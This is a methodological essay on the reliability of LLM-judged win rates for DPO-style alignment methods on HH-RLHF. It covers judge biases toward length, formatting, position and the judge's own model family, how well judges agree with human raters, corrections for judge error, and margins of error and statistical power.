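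D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this happened in one of their own experiments. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers from a stronger model, which made its responses 1,883 characters longer on average. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 6.99 points, the second-largest gain among their 20 combinations of dataset and training method. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known answers, the same combination gained at most 2.45 points on one version and 5.05 on the other, well short of the best results. But an average increase doesn't show that every answer was too long, and they didn't test the explanation. They suggest prompting models for shorter and longer answers to fill the gap.

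Hu and colleagues object in principle to correcting for length afterwards. They compared human votes with the judge's ordinary and length-controlled win rates for GPT-4 under three instructions, the last of which asks for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| Instruction | Human raters | Judge, ordinary | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
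| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The corrected figures are further from the human ones in every row. This doesn't quite refute the method, because the raters judged the answers at their actual lengths, while the correction predicts what the verdicts would be at equal length. The disagreement is about whether length is part of quality. It often is when someone asks for an essay, but not when someone asks for the sum of 7 and 2.

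Hu and colleagues prefer to match answers by length before judging them. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length bands, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and compared each tested answer with the reference in the same band. They then measured how much DPO improved the Tulu 2 models, whose answers were roughly 80 words longer after DPO.

| Model size | Gain from DPO, usual references | Gain from DPO, references of similar length |
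|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.73 points | 3.20 points |
| 13 billion | 6.47 points | 5.10 points |
| 70 billion | 8.33 points | 6.96 points |

After matching lengths, 68% to 84% of DPO's gain in win rate remains. But these win rates are all below 20%, and matching lengths raises them, so the same difference in quality adds more percentage points. In log-odds, only 53% to 67% of the gain remains. DPO improved these models, but by less than the ordinary test indicated.

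A paper that tests on HH-RLHF could make a similar correction. The chosen responses vary widely in length (Park and colleagues report a mean of 80 tokens and a standard deviation of 74), so even a wordy model would probably have some answers about as long as the reference. The regression would have to work without difficulty estimates from over 100 other models. Alternatively, the paper could report separate win rates for prompts where the model's answer was longer than the reference and prompts where it was shorter.

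Correcting for length doesn't make the test secure, because outputs with no useful content can still raise automatic win rates.

### Bold text, lists and emojis

Formatting can sway a judge even when the words stay the same. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) took responses that contained a given feature, removed it, and had several judges compare the two versions. Each feature was tested on 200 pairs, with ties counted as half a win, so the version with the feature would win close to 50% of the time if the judge were unbiased.

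| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo's preference for the version with it |
|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% |
| Affirmative opening | 88.8% |
| Link | 87.3% |
| Emoji | 86.8% |
| Exclamation mark | 80.5% |
| List | 75.8% |

People like some of these features too. In votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of preferred responses contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of the others. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. Stronger models may use more bold text, so these counts are weaker evidence of bias than the paired test.

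Replacing GPT-4 with a reward model can reverse a bias. One reward model in the study chose the version with emojis 15% of the time, but the one with bold text 95.5% of the time. Reward models easily pick up such preferences from their training data. When Zhang and colleagues included pairs in which the response with a list won as 0.7% of a reward model's training data, the model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%.

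Formatting probably matters little when Pythia, trained on HH-RLHF's mostly plain text, is compared with a reference from the same dataset. The risk is greater for a newer chat model that already uses bold and bullet points, because the reference is a short, plain reply from 2022. The simplest remedy is to strip the formatting from both responses before judging. A regression like the one that corrects for length could also include formatting, as Dubois and colleagues suggest.

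### Which response comes first

Position bias varies between judges in direction as well as size. *MTalk-Bench* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the first response by 4.74%, while the judge of reasoning traces in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* leaned towards the second.

Randomizing the order of the responses keeps position bias from favoring either model, but the bias still affects the win rate. Suppose a judge always picks the first response on 20% of prompts and prefers the tested model's response on 70% of the rest. If the tested model always came first, its win rate would be 76%. With random order it is 66%, because the 20% of prompts decided by position split evenly. Under random order, position bias therefore pulls win rates towards 50% and makes differences between methods look smaller.

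Judging each pair in both orders produces a tie when the judge's choice depends on the order. If ties count as half a win, the expected win rate is still 66%, but it varies less by chance. The expected win rate rises to 70% if the researcher drops ties and falls to 56% if ties count as losses.

Dropping ties instead of counting them as half a win can change a win rate considerably. In Qu and colleagues' test, which had many ties, it would raise rDPO's win rate from 61% to 68%.

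### A judge's own relatives

Judges also tend to favour text from their own model or its developer's other models. Dubois and colleagues had three judges compare several models with GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large gave its own answers a win rate of 45.5%, whereas GPT-4 Turbo gave them 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus gave them 28.2%. But Mistral Large also gave the other models higher win rates than the other judges did, so the gap overstates its self-preference. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order.

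*Play Favorites* (2025) separates self-preference from general leniency by comparing each judge's scores with human scores for the same responses. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own output, and judges from both families overrated output from related models. Llama judges underrated their own output on faithfulness. Controlling for length barely changed the estimates, so a preference for length doesn't fully explain the bias.

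This bias should have little effect in the original HH-RLHF test, where GPT-4 compares output from Pythia with responses from early Anthropic models, because neither belongs to GPT-4's family. The bias could return if the model being tested was trained on GPT-4's writing, since it may have picked up GPT-4's style.

If the same model labels the preference pairs and later serves as the judge, the trained model learns the judge's preferences, including its mistakes, and is then rewarded for them. HH-RLHF has an advantage here because people labeled its pairs. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback's pairs, and AlpacaEval 2 uses a version of GPT-4 as the judge, so AlpacaEval 2 results may be inflated for models trained on UltraFeedback.

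D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiments hint that training on a judge's labels can teach a model the judge's preferences. In one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo chose the better of two answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In another, it rewrote the model's answers. Training on its choices gave the larger maximum gain on AlpacaEval (7.63 points against 5.08), but training on its rewrites gave the larger gain on one version of MixEval-Hard (7.65 against 4.65). However, GPT-4 Turbo shaped both datasets, and the paper doesn't test the effect of using the same model as labeller and judge. A clean test would train the same model on labels from two different labellers and have both labellers judge both results.

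### A question about helpfulness only

The judge is usually asked which response is "more helpful", but this question doesn't match the labels in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. How much this matters depends on how many harmlessness prompts a test includes.

The size of the training sets suggests that papers usually include both the helpfulness and harmlessness data. Rafailov and colleagues describe 170,000 dialogues and Lu and colleagues 161,000, but there are only about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons. Harmlessness prompts make up 27% of the full test set, so if their share was the same in Lu and colleagues' random sample of 256 test prompts, the sample would include about 69 of them. The share in the original DPO test may differ because it used only single-turn conversations.

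A refusal is often the right response to these prompts, and whether it wins depends on how the judge interprets "helpful". GPT-4 may count safety as part of helpfulness, as it seemed to when it preferred the DPO model's refusal to help find a home address, or it may count a refusal as a failure to answer.

Suppose a model wins 55% of the helpfulness comparisons and refuses every harmful request. If the judge prefers 80% of its refusals to the reference responses, its overall win rate is about 62%. If the judge prefers 20% of them, it is about 46%. The same model can therefore win or lose overall against the reference responses, depending on how often the judge prefers refusals.

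The mismatch can also affect the ranking of methods. A method that learns the harmlessness labels well will refuse more often, and a judge that applies a narrow standard of helpfulness will score those refusals lower. Wu and colleagues reused the original question word for word, and Park and colleagues used a similar prompt, so both tests carry this risk.

Qu and colleagues instead asked the judge for the more "helpful and harmless" response. This leaves the judge to choose between the two criteria when they conflict, and it could reward a model for refusing harmless requests. Separate win rates for the two parts of the data, each using a question that matches how workers labelled that part, would show whether a gain comes from better help, safer refusals or a change in how often the model refuses.

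## Do other judges and people reach the same verdict?

The case for using GPT-4 in place of human raters rests largely on a small study in the DPO paper. The study covered summaries of Reddit posts but not dialogue, and under one of two sets of instructions, GPT-4 preferred a different method than the human raters did. Later studies show that language-model judges often disagree with people about individual responses. Some of these judges still rank systems much as people do, but others rank them very differently.

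### The human study in the DPO paper

DPO's developers recruited 25 volunteers, mainly computer science students and recent graduates at Stanford, and asked each to compare 25 pairs of summaries. One summary in each pair came from PPO at temperature 0, its best setting. The other came from DPO, SFT, or PPO at temperature 1, the weakest of the methods. GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, once with the plain instructions and once with the longer ones that ask for a concise summary.

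| | DPO | SFT | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate against PPO at temperature 0, human raters | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Same, GPT-4 with plain instructions | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Same, GPT-4 with longer instructions | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4 (plain) agrees with a human rater | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4 (longer) agrees with a human rater | 67% | 79% | 85% |
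| Two human raters agree | 65% | Not measured | 87% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, so DPO's developers concluded that it was a reasonable proxy for human raters.

The win rates in the same table are less reassuring. GPT-4 scored all three methods lower than people did, whichever instructions it received. It scored the SFT model 11 or 16 points lower, depending on the instructions. People preferred DPO to PPO 58% of the time, but GPT-4 preferred PPO when given the plain instructions, even though these contained the same question the volunteers had answered.

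DPO's developers chose the longer instructions for GPT-4 because the resulting win rates were closer to the human ones, but they also cite the same human judgments as evidence that GPT-4 is reliable. A stricter check would have tested the chosen instructions on new comparisons.

In the comparison of DPO with PPO, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often with the plain instructions than with the longer ones, even though its win rate for DPO was further from theirs. If all the percentages cover the same comparisons, then with the plain instructions, GPT-4 in 20.5% of cases rejected a DPO summary that people preferred, and in 9.5% it made the opposite error. With the longer instructions, the figures were 18.5% and 14.5%, so GPT-4 made more errors in total, but more of them cancelled out in the win rate.

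Agreement also depends on how different the two systems are. Two people agreed 87% of the time when one system was clearly worse, but only 65% of the time when comparing DPO with PPO. Some of that agreement is chance, since two people who each chose DPO at random 58% of the time would agree on 51% of the pairs. Cohen's κ corrects for this, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two raters' 65% agreement gives a κ of only about 0.28, so GPT-4 matched a low human standard.

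The volunteers never compared a model's summary with a human-written one, so the study didn't test the kind of comparison that produced DPO's 61% win rate on TL;DR.

### Human checks on dialogue

The DPO paper reports no human check of GPT-4's verdicts on HH-RLHF, which differs from the paper's summarization experiment in its task, instructions and reference responses. Other papers provide only partial evidence.

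*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) reports that GPT-4 matched human preferences 86.3% of the time on average. The comparison used stored labels for existing datasets and 1,000 newly labelled samples for the model's own responses. Agreement was much lower when Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel HH-RLHF. An average over several datasets can hide a weak result on one of them. The paper also describes GPT-4 as highly accurate in clear-cut cases but notes that others are hard to judge.

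In *TencentLLMEval* (2023), GPT-4 agreed with people less than people agreed with each other (0.41 versus 0.63). It was particularly inaccurate on reasoning and on dialogues with several turns. GPT-4 scored each answer separately instead of choosing between two, so the result doesn't directly contradict the DPO study.

People have also compared trained models with the chosen responses in HH-RLHF. *RRHF* (2023) introduces a method that trains a model to rank responses. Human annotators preferred its output to the chosen responses in 59% of comparisons, tied them in 30% and preferred the chosen responses in 11%, which is a win rate of 74% if a tie counts as half a win. But annotators showed almost no preference between the same model and one trained by PPO, which it beat in 27% of comparisons, tied in 48% and lost to in 25%. The table of these results includes no language-model judge, so it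 doesn't show whether one would have agreed.

### Two judges on the same test

On HH-RLHF, changing the judge can change whether DPO appears to improve on the SFT model. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a variant of DPO that models preferences at each step of a response instead of over the whole text, and reports win rates against the reference responses from two judges. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, standard DPO scored 87.5%, one point above the SFT model's 86.5%. With Llama 3 70B, it scored 86.2%, more than five points below the SFT model's 91.5%.

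The two judges gave the same verdict 90% of the time, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.35. High win rates make chance agreement likely. Two judges who each picked the model's response on a random 90% of prompts would agree 82% of the time. High raw agreement on a saturated test is therefore weak evidence that the judges recognize the same differences in quality. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, the rank correlation between the two judges' win rates was 0.71, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

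Other papers found more consistent results. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) used gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1-mini as judges on two datasets. The two judges produced nearly the same win rates, with κ at 0.56 and 0.61, but both come from OpenAI and may share preferences. The paper also tested the judges on the datasets' own rejected responses, which won well under half of their comparisons. This is a simple way to detect a judge that can't distinguish good responses from bad ones.

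*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compared a new reinforcement-learning method directly with the method it modifies. It used two datasets, two judges from different developers (GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-2-27B), and three versions of the instructions. The judges agreed moderately (κ = 0.52 and 0.46), but the new method won more than half of the comparisons in all 12 combinations.

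| Dataset | Lowest win rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KGRec | 50.1% | 56.0% |
| Goodreads | 67.3% | 75.0% |

The new method's advantage on Goodreads is large enough to hold when the judge or instructions change. On KGRec, its highest and lowest win rates came from different judges given the same instructions. Its win rate was six points above parity with Gemma-2-27B as the judge and practically at parity with GPT-OSS-120B.

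### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

Agreement between judges doesn't show whether they agree with people. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* with 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, in which a user had compared two anonymous responses and voted for one. The responses came from nine systems. Five judges compared each pair in both orders, and a judge's verdict counted as a tie unless it picked the same response both times.

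Han and Kim registered their hypotheses, instructions and analysis code before collecting the main results, so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They predicted that the judges would often disagree with individual votes (a median κ below 0.6) but still rank the systems much as the voters did (a median Kendall's τ above 0.8). The prediction about individual votes held, with a median κ of 0.22, but the one about rankings failed, with a median τ of 0.67.

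| Judge | κ with human votes | τ with human ranking | Pairs of systems in a different order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 |

The low values of κ understate how well the judges agreed with voters. Han and Kim excluded battles that users had called a tie, but the judges called 12% to 22% of the remaining battles ties, and each of those counts as a disagreement. Without these ties, the published figures imply that GPT-6 Luna agreed with voters about 54% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite about 70%, assuming that voters chose the left and right responses equally often. By comparison, two people agreed 65% of the time on DPO and PPO. Each battle also has only one vote, so a voter with unusual preferences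 can make a good judge look wrong.

A ranking averages over many votes, so this noise explains less of the difference in τ. GPT-6 Luna's ranking was nearly unrelated to the human one. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, and Han and Kim can't tell whether the model or the setting was responsible. Without Luna, the median τ rises to 0.778, which is still below their threshold.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku 4.5 did. Larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but Han and Kim didn't test this explanation. A stronger judge isn't necessarily a better substitute for human voters, who may themselves be wrong.

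More verdicts help only if the judge tends to prefer the same system as people. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 or 100 verdicts for each of the 23 pairs of systems in which the human win rate was at least ten points from 50%. With 25 verdicts, Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite reliably reached the human conclusion on 22 of the pairs. Human votes needed samples of 50 or more on eight pairs, so these two judges were less noisy than individual voters. Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna did not reliably reach the human conclusion at any sample size on 6, 8 and 16 pairs, respectively.

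The study is small, with nine systems, 33 pairs with data and one set of instructions. Han and Kim dropped a sixth judge after they had seen the results for the three Claude models. Their reason is that they never opened the additional hosting account, but dropping the judge still departs from the registered plan. As with the study of 22 anchors, the values of τ don't carry over to variants of DPO.

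### What a second judge adds

Researchers without human labels can repeat a test with another judge and report only the conclusions on which both judges agree. Han and Kim tried this with the three low-cost judges on the 23 pairs of systems for which human votes gave a statistically significant winner.

| Judge or judges | Significant conclusions, of 23 | Conclusions that match human votes |
|---|---|---|
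| Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 |

On average, requiring two judges to agree raised the share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%. All of that gain came from filtering out GPT-6 Luna's errors, which also left 15 of the 23 comparisons without a conclusion. Pairing Haiku 4.5 with Flash-Lite didn't improve accuracy because both made the same single mistake. Without human labels, a researcher can't tell whether two judges agree because both are right or because they share an error.

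The three low-cost judges often disagree with people on the same battles. When all three picked a winner, they all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of battles, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Unusual votes could explain part of this excess. Such votes average out within each pair of systems, and the three judges shared a wrong conclusion on only one of the 23 pairs.

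Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar pattern in a different test, where judges score responses against written criteria. They compared three language-model judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no explanation. On the cases that each decision model got wrong most confidently, more than 85% of the language models' verdicts made the same error. If the errors were independent, about half would have.

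On assistant replies from HelpSteer2, one group of four judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Their average κ, weighted to penalize larger score differences more heavily, was 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the human labels. Most of the judges also scored responses lower than people did on most of the graded datasets. Rao and Callison-Burch note that raters' unstated conventions could cause this, so the gap may reflect a different standard as well as mistakes.

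### Correcting a win rate for the judge's errors

Researchers can use a sample of human labels to correct a judge's results as well as to choose a suitable judge. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make this correction with a formula that epidemiologists developed in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The correction requires two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is how often it picks the model's response when people prefer that response. Specificity is how often it picks the reference when people prefer the reference. If θ is the win rate that people would give the model, the judge's expected win rate is

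$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity}\cdot\theta + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\theta)$$

The first term counts the model's deserved wins and the second its undeserved ones. Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose that a judge compares the responses of methods A and B with the same references on 300 prompts.

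| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which people prefer the model's response | 200 | 165 |
| Judge also picks the model's response | 150 (sensitivity 0.75) | 132 (sensitivity 0.80) |
| Prompts on which people prefer the reference | 100 | 135 |
| Judge wrongly picks the model's response | 30 (specificity 0.70) | 54 (specificity 0.60) |
| Observed win rate | 180/300 = 60% | 186/300 = 62% |
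| Corrected win rate | 0.30/0.45 = 66.7% | 0.22/0.40 = 55% |

The judge puts B two points ahead, but people would put A almost 12 points ahead. The judge gives more undeserved wins to B than to A, which could happen if B wrote longer answers and the judge favoured length.

The order changes only because the judge errs differently on the two methods. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity on A applied to both, B's corrected win rate would be 71.1% and B would stay ahead. Error rates that are the same for all methods shrink the differences between them without changing their order, provided that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than one. With the values for A, a true gap of ten points would appear as 4.5 points.

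Unequal error rates also occur in real tests, such as the DPO study. Its percentages imply that GPT-4, with the longer instructions, agreed with people on about 66% of the pairs in which they preferred PPO to DPO, and on about 91% of those in which they preferred PPO to the SFT model. GPT-4 put DPO's win rate against PPO 22 points above SFT's, while people put it 15 points above. The samples are small enough that chance could explain this seven-point difference.

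### What the correction costs

To correct both win rates, a researcher needs people to compare a sample of each method's responses with the references. To estimate sensitivity, the sample must include enough cases in which people prefer the model's response, and to estimate specificity, enough in which they prefer the reference. The labels already in HH-RLHF can't be used for this because they compare two stored responses, not the new model's output with a reference.

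The correction also makes the result less certain. With *p* for the observed win rate, *n* for the number of test prompts, *q*<sub>1</sub> for sensitivity, *q*<sub>0</sub> for specificity, and *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub> for the numbers of human labels behind them, the variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

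The last two terms in the numerator come from the limited number of human labels. The denominator is below one for any imperfect judge, so dividing by it enlarges the error from every source.

In the example, suppose the test has 500 prompts and people label 200 comparisons per method, preferring the model in 100 and the reference in 100. Without the correction, each win rate has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. With the correction, the margins are about 17 points for A and 19 for B. A's lead of almost 12 points has a margin of about 25, so the researcher couldn't say which method was better. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the margins on the two win rates would be about 14 and 15 points.

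It would be better to use the human labels directly. If people compared 200 randomly chosen responses from each method with the references, the margins of error would be about 7 points each, small enough to detect A's lead. Lee and colleagues derive a condition under which the correction is more precise than the same number of human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini met it when judging GPT-4's responses, so whether the correction improves precision depends on the task as well as the judge.

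Their experiment with six older models on Chatbot Arena shows both the benefit and the drawback. They repeatedly set aside 10% of the human-labelled comparisons to estimate the judge's errors, then checked how often the remaining data reproduced the full human ranking.

| Judge | Human ranking recovered, uncorrected | Human ranking recovered, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 37% |
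| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of comparisons set aside | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped the judges whose rankings were usually wrong. GPT-4.1's ranking was already right most of the time, and the noise from a small set of human labels made it worse. With more labels, the correction improved GPT-4.1's ranking too.

The formula assumes the human label is correct. If two people agree on only 65% of comparisons, some of the judge's apparent errors are disagreements between people. A researcher would then need several raters per comparison and a rule for combining their votes.

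The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the labelled sample as on the test. It still works if the model's win rate differs between the two, which is an advantage over several alternatives that Lee and colleagues examined. But labels for DPO's responses can correct a new method's win rate only if the judge errs at the same rate on both methods' responses, and in that case the correction wouldn't change which method ranks higher.

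## How large a gain can a few hundred prompts show?

On 256 prompts, the difference between two methods' win rates has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, which is larger than many of the gains over DPO that papers report. Comparing the methods prompt by prompt can shrink that margin. The margin also leaves out differences between training runs, and it understates the error if researchers try several settings on the same prompts and report the best one.

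### The margin of error

Suppose the judge can't declare ties, so each verdict scores 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. If the true win rate is *p*, one verdict has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). An average of *n* independent verdicts has a variance *n* times smaller, and the square root of that is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The observed win rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time. For a win rate of 60% on 100 prompts, the standard error is 4.9 points, so this margin is 9.6 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

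When two methods answer separate sets of prompts, the variances of their win rates add, so the difference between the two rates is less certain than either rate alone. The table is for win rates near 60%, with all margins and gaps in percentage points. The last column gives the true gap that a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.

| Prompts per method | Margin, one win rate | Margin, difference | Gap detected with 80% power |
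|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6 | 13.6 | 19.4 |
| 256 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 12.1 |
| 500 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| 805 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 1,530 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

Distinguishing a 55% win rate from a 60% win rate takes about 1,530 prompts per method. With 256 prompts, the test would detect that gap only about 21% of the time. The observed gap would have to be at least 8.5 points to be significant, so a test that detected the true 5-point gap would overstate it by at least 70%.

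By the same formula, β-DPO's 5.56-point gain over standard DPO would exceed its margin of error only with at least 615 prompts per method, and Wu and colleagues don't state how many they used. Card and colleagues found in 2020 that standard test sets in language research are too small to detect many of the effects papers report. The software library *evalci* (2026) can calculate how many test items a comparison needs, and its documentation paper cites that finding.

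Ties narrow the margin of error because a tie scores half a point, which is never far from the average. The variance of one verdict is *w* + *t*/4 − *p*², where *w* is the share of wins, *t* is the share of ties and *p* is the win rate with ties counted as half. In Qu and colleagues' test on 800 prompts, rDPO's win rate of 61% has a margin of 2.6 points, instead of the 3.4 it would have without ties. PACMR-DPO's lead of 0.9 points over rDPO is still well within the unpaired margin of 3.6.

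Extra decimal places can make a result look more precise than it is. Shashidhar and colleagues report win rates such as 43.281%, with no margins of error in their results table. They tested 2D-DPO, which scores each segment of a response separately, and a version designed to withstand errors in those scores. The win rates match 277 wins out of 640 for 2D-DPO without such errors, 238 for 2D-DPO with them, and 292 for the robust version with them. If 640 was the number of comparisons, each win rate has a margin of almost four points. The robust version's lead of 8.4 points over 2D-DPO with errors exceeds its margin of 5.4, but its lead of 2.3 points over 2D-DPO without errors is within the margin. The paper may use "win rate" to mean accuracy on stored pairs, but the margin formula applies to any percentage of prompts.

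### Comparing methods on the same prompts

Two methods tend to win on the same prompts, because some reference responses are weak and others strong. If the sample happens to contain many weak references, both win rates go up, but the difference between them barely changes. A paired analysis takes this into account. It subtracts method B's score from method A's on each prompt and uses the standard deviation of those differences:

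$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{\text{sd}(a_i - b_i)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting paired differences and their standard errors when a paper compares several models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the calculation to more than two models at once.

For wins and losses, the usual paired test is McNemar's. Suppose both methods answer the same 256 prompts, with these results against the reference responses:

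| | B wins | B loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A wins** | 121 | 33 | 154 |
| **A loses** | 20 | 82 | 102 |
| **Total** | 141 | 115 | 256 |

A's win rate is 60.2% and B's is 55.1%. McNemar's test ignores the 203 prompts on which both methods won or both lost. If the methods were equally good, each of the other 53 prompts would be equally likely to favour A or B. The test measures how far the split of 33 to 20 is from even:

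$$\chi^2 = \frac{(33-20)^2}{33+20} = 3.19$$

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.07). An unpaired test on the same win rates gives p = 0.24. Pairing reduces the margin of error on the five-point difference from 8.5 points to 5.5, which is still too wide to rule out chance. With verdicts in these proportions, a paired test would need about 630 prompts for 80% power, and an unpaired test would need about 1,480 per method.

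The benefit of pairing depends on how often the two methods get the same verdict on a prompt, and there would be no benefit if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Wang as showing that pairing can make a test several times more powerful.

Readers can't run a paired test from two published win rates. In the example, with 154 wins for A and 141 for B, the verdicts could differ on as few as 13 prompts or as many as 217, so the p-value could be anywhere from below 0.001 to 0.38. To calculate it, readers need the four counts in the table or the verdicts on each prompt.

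### What the margin leaves out

An interval calculated over prompts describes one trained model, as one judge sees it. It covers some sources of variation and misses others.

| Source of variation | Does the interval cover it? | What reduces or reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test prompts | Yes | More prompts |
| Random sampling of responses | Yes | More prompts, or several responses to each |
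| Random changes when a judge repeats a comparison | Yes | More prompts, or repeated verdicts |
| Consistent judge bias | No | Human labels |
| Training seed | No | Repeated training runs |

Sampling several responses to each prompt reduces the margin of error, but only up to a point. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of winning on half the prompts and a 30% chance on the others, for an overall win rate of 60%. With one response to each of 256 prompts, the margin is 6.0 points. With four responses per prompt it falls to 4.4, and with an unlimited number it would still be 3.7, because the prompts themselves are a random sample.

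Four responses to each of 256 prompts produce 1,024 verdicts. Using 1,024 in the formula gives a margin of 3.0 points, which is too narrow because verdicts on the same prompt are correlated. The correct calculation averages the four verdicts on each prompt and finds the standard error of the 256 averages. HH-RLHF has about 8,500 test pairs, so it would be better to use 1,024 different prompts, for which the 3.0-point margin is correct.

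Reported margins of error may often be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If that is true of a reported margin of error of six points, the correct margin is 10 to 15 points.

Miller also suggests using the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, when available. In a win-rate test, a researcher could record a judge's 70% probability of answering "A" as 0.7 instead of a full win. Miller advises against changing the sampling temperature just to reduce noise. The win rate at temperature 0 may differ from the win rate at the temperature people will use.

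Adding prompts doesn't reduce a consistent bias in the judge. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If people preferred the model's responses exactly half the time, this judge would give it a win rate of 60%. With 10,000 prompts, the margin of error would be about one point, but the win rate would still be ten points too high.

The training seed determines random choices such as the order of the examples. A paper that trains each method once compares two models, but its conclusion is usually about the methods. Suppose a method's true win rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of, say, two points (the next section gives measured values). With 256 prompts per model, the unpaired margin on the difference then rises from 8.5 points to 10.1. Even with unlimited prompts it would be 5.5, so one training run per method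 couldn't reliably show a five-point gain.

Zhang and Ranganath's results suggest how much training can matter. They trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF with reinforcement learning, using four values of β, and measured win rates against the starting model.

| β | Win rate | Error figure in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.46% | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 63.93% | 1.24 |
| 0.1 | 69.44% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 54.60% | 0.67 |

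The dip at β = 0.01 is several times larger than the error figures, which are presumably standard errors, and a steady effect of β wouldn't produce it. Zhang and Ranganath attribute much of the variation to how well the optimization went, because the final training loss predicted the win rate better than β did across all their reinforcement-learning experiments. They recommend training with several seeds. DPO may vary less, since it avoids reinforcement learning.

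### Reporting the best of several settings

Researchers often try several temperatures, checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) or values of β, and report the best result. The setting with the highest win rate may be better than the others, but its measured win rate is also likely to be too high by chance. If five settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest result will on average be 1.16 standard errors above the true win rate. With 256 prompts and a true win rate of 60%, that is 3.6 percentage points.

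Win rates for settings tested on the same prompts share some random error, which raises or lowers them all together and so can't make one setting stand out. The last column below assumes a correlation of 0.58 between verdicts, as in the McNemar example.

| Equally good settings tried | Expected spurious gain, independent errors | Expected spurious gain, same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 points | 1.1 points |
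| 5 | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 4.7 points | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 5.7 points | 3.7 points |

The two spurious gains roughly cancel if the baseline gets as many tries as the new method, but not if researchers tune only their own method and run DPO with its default settings.

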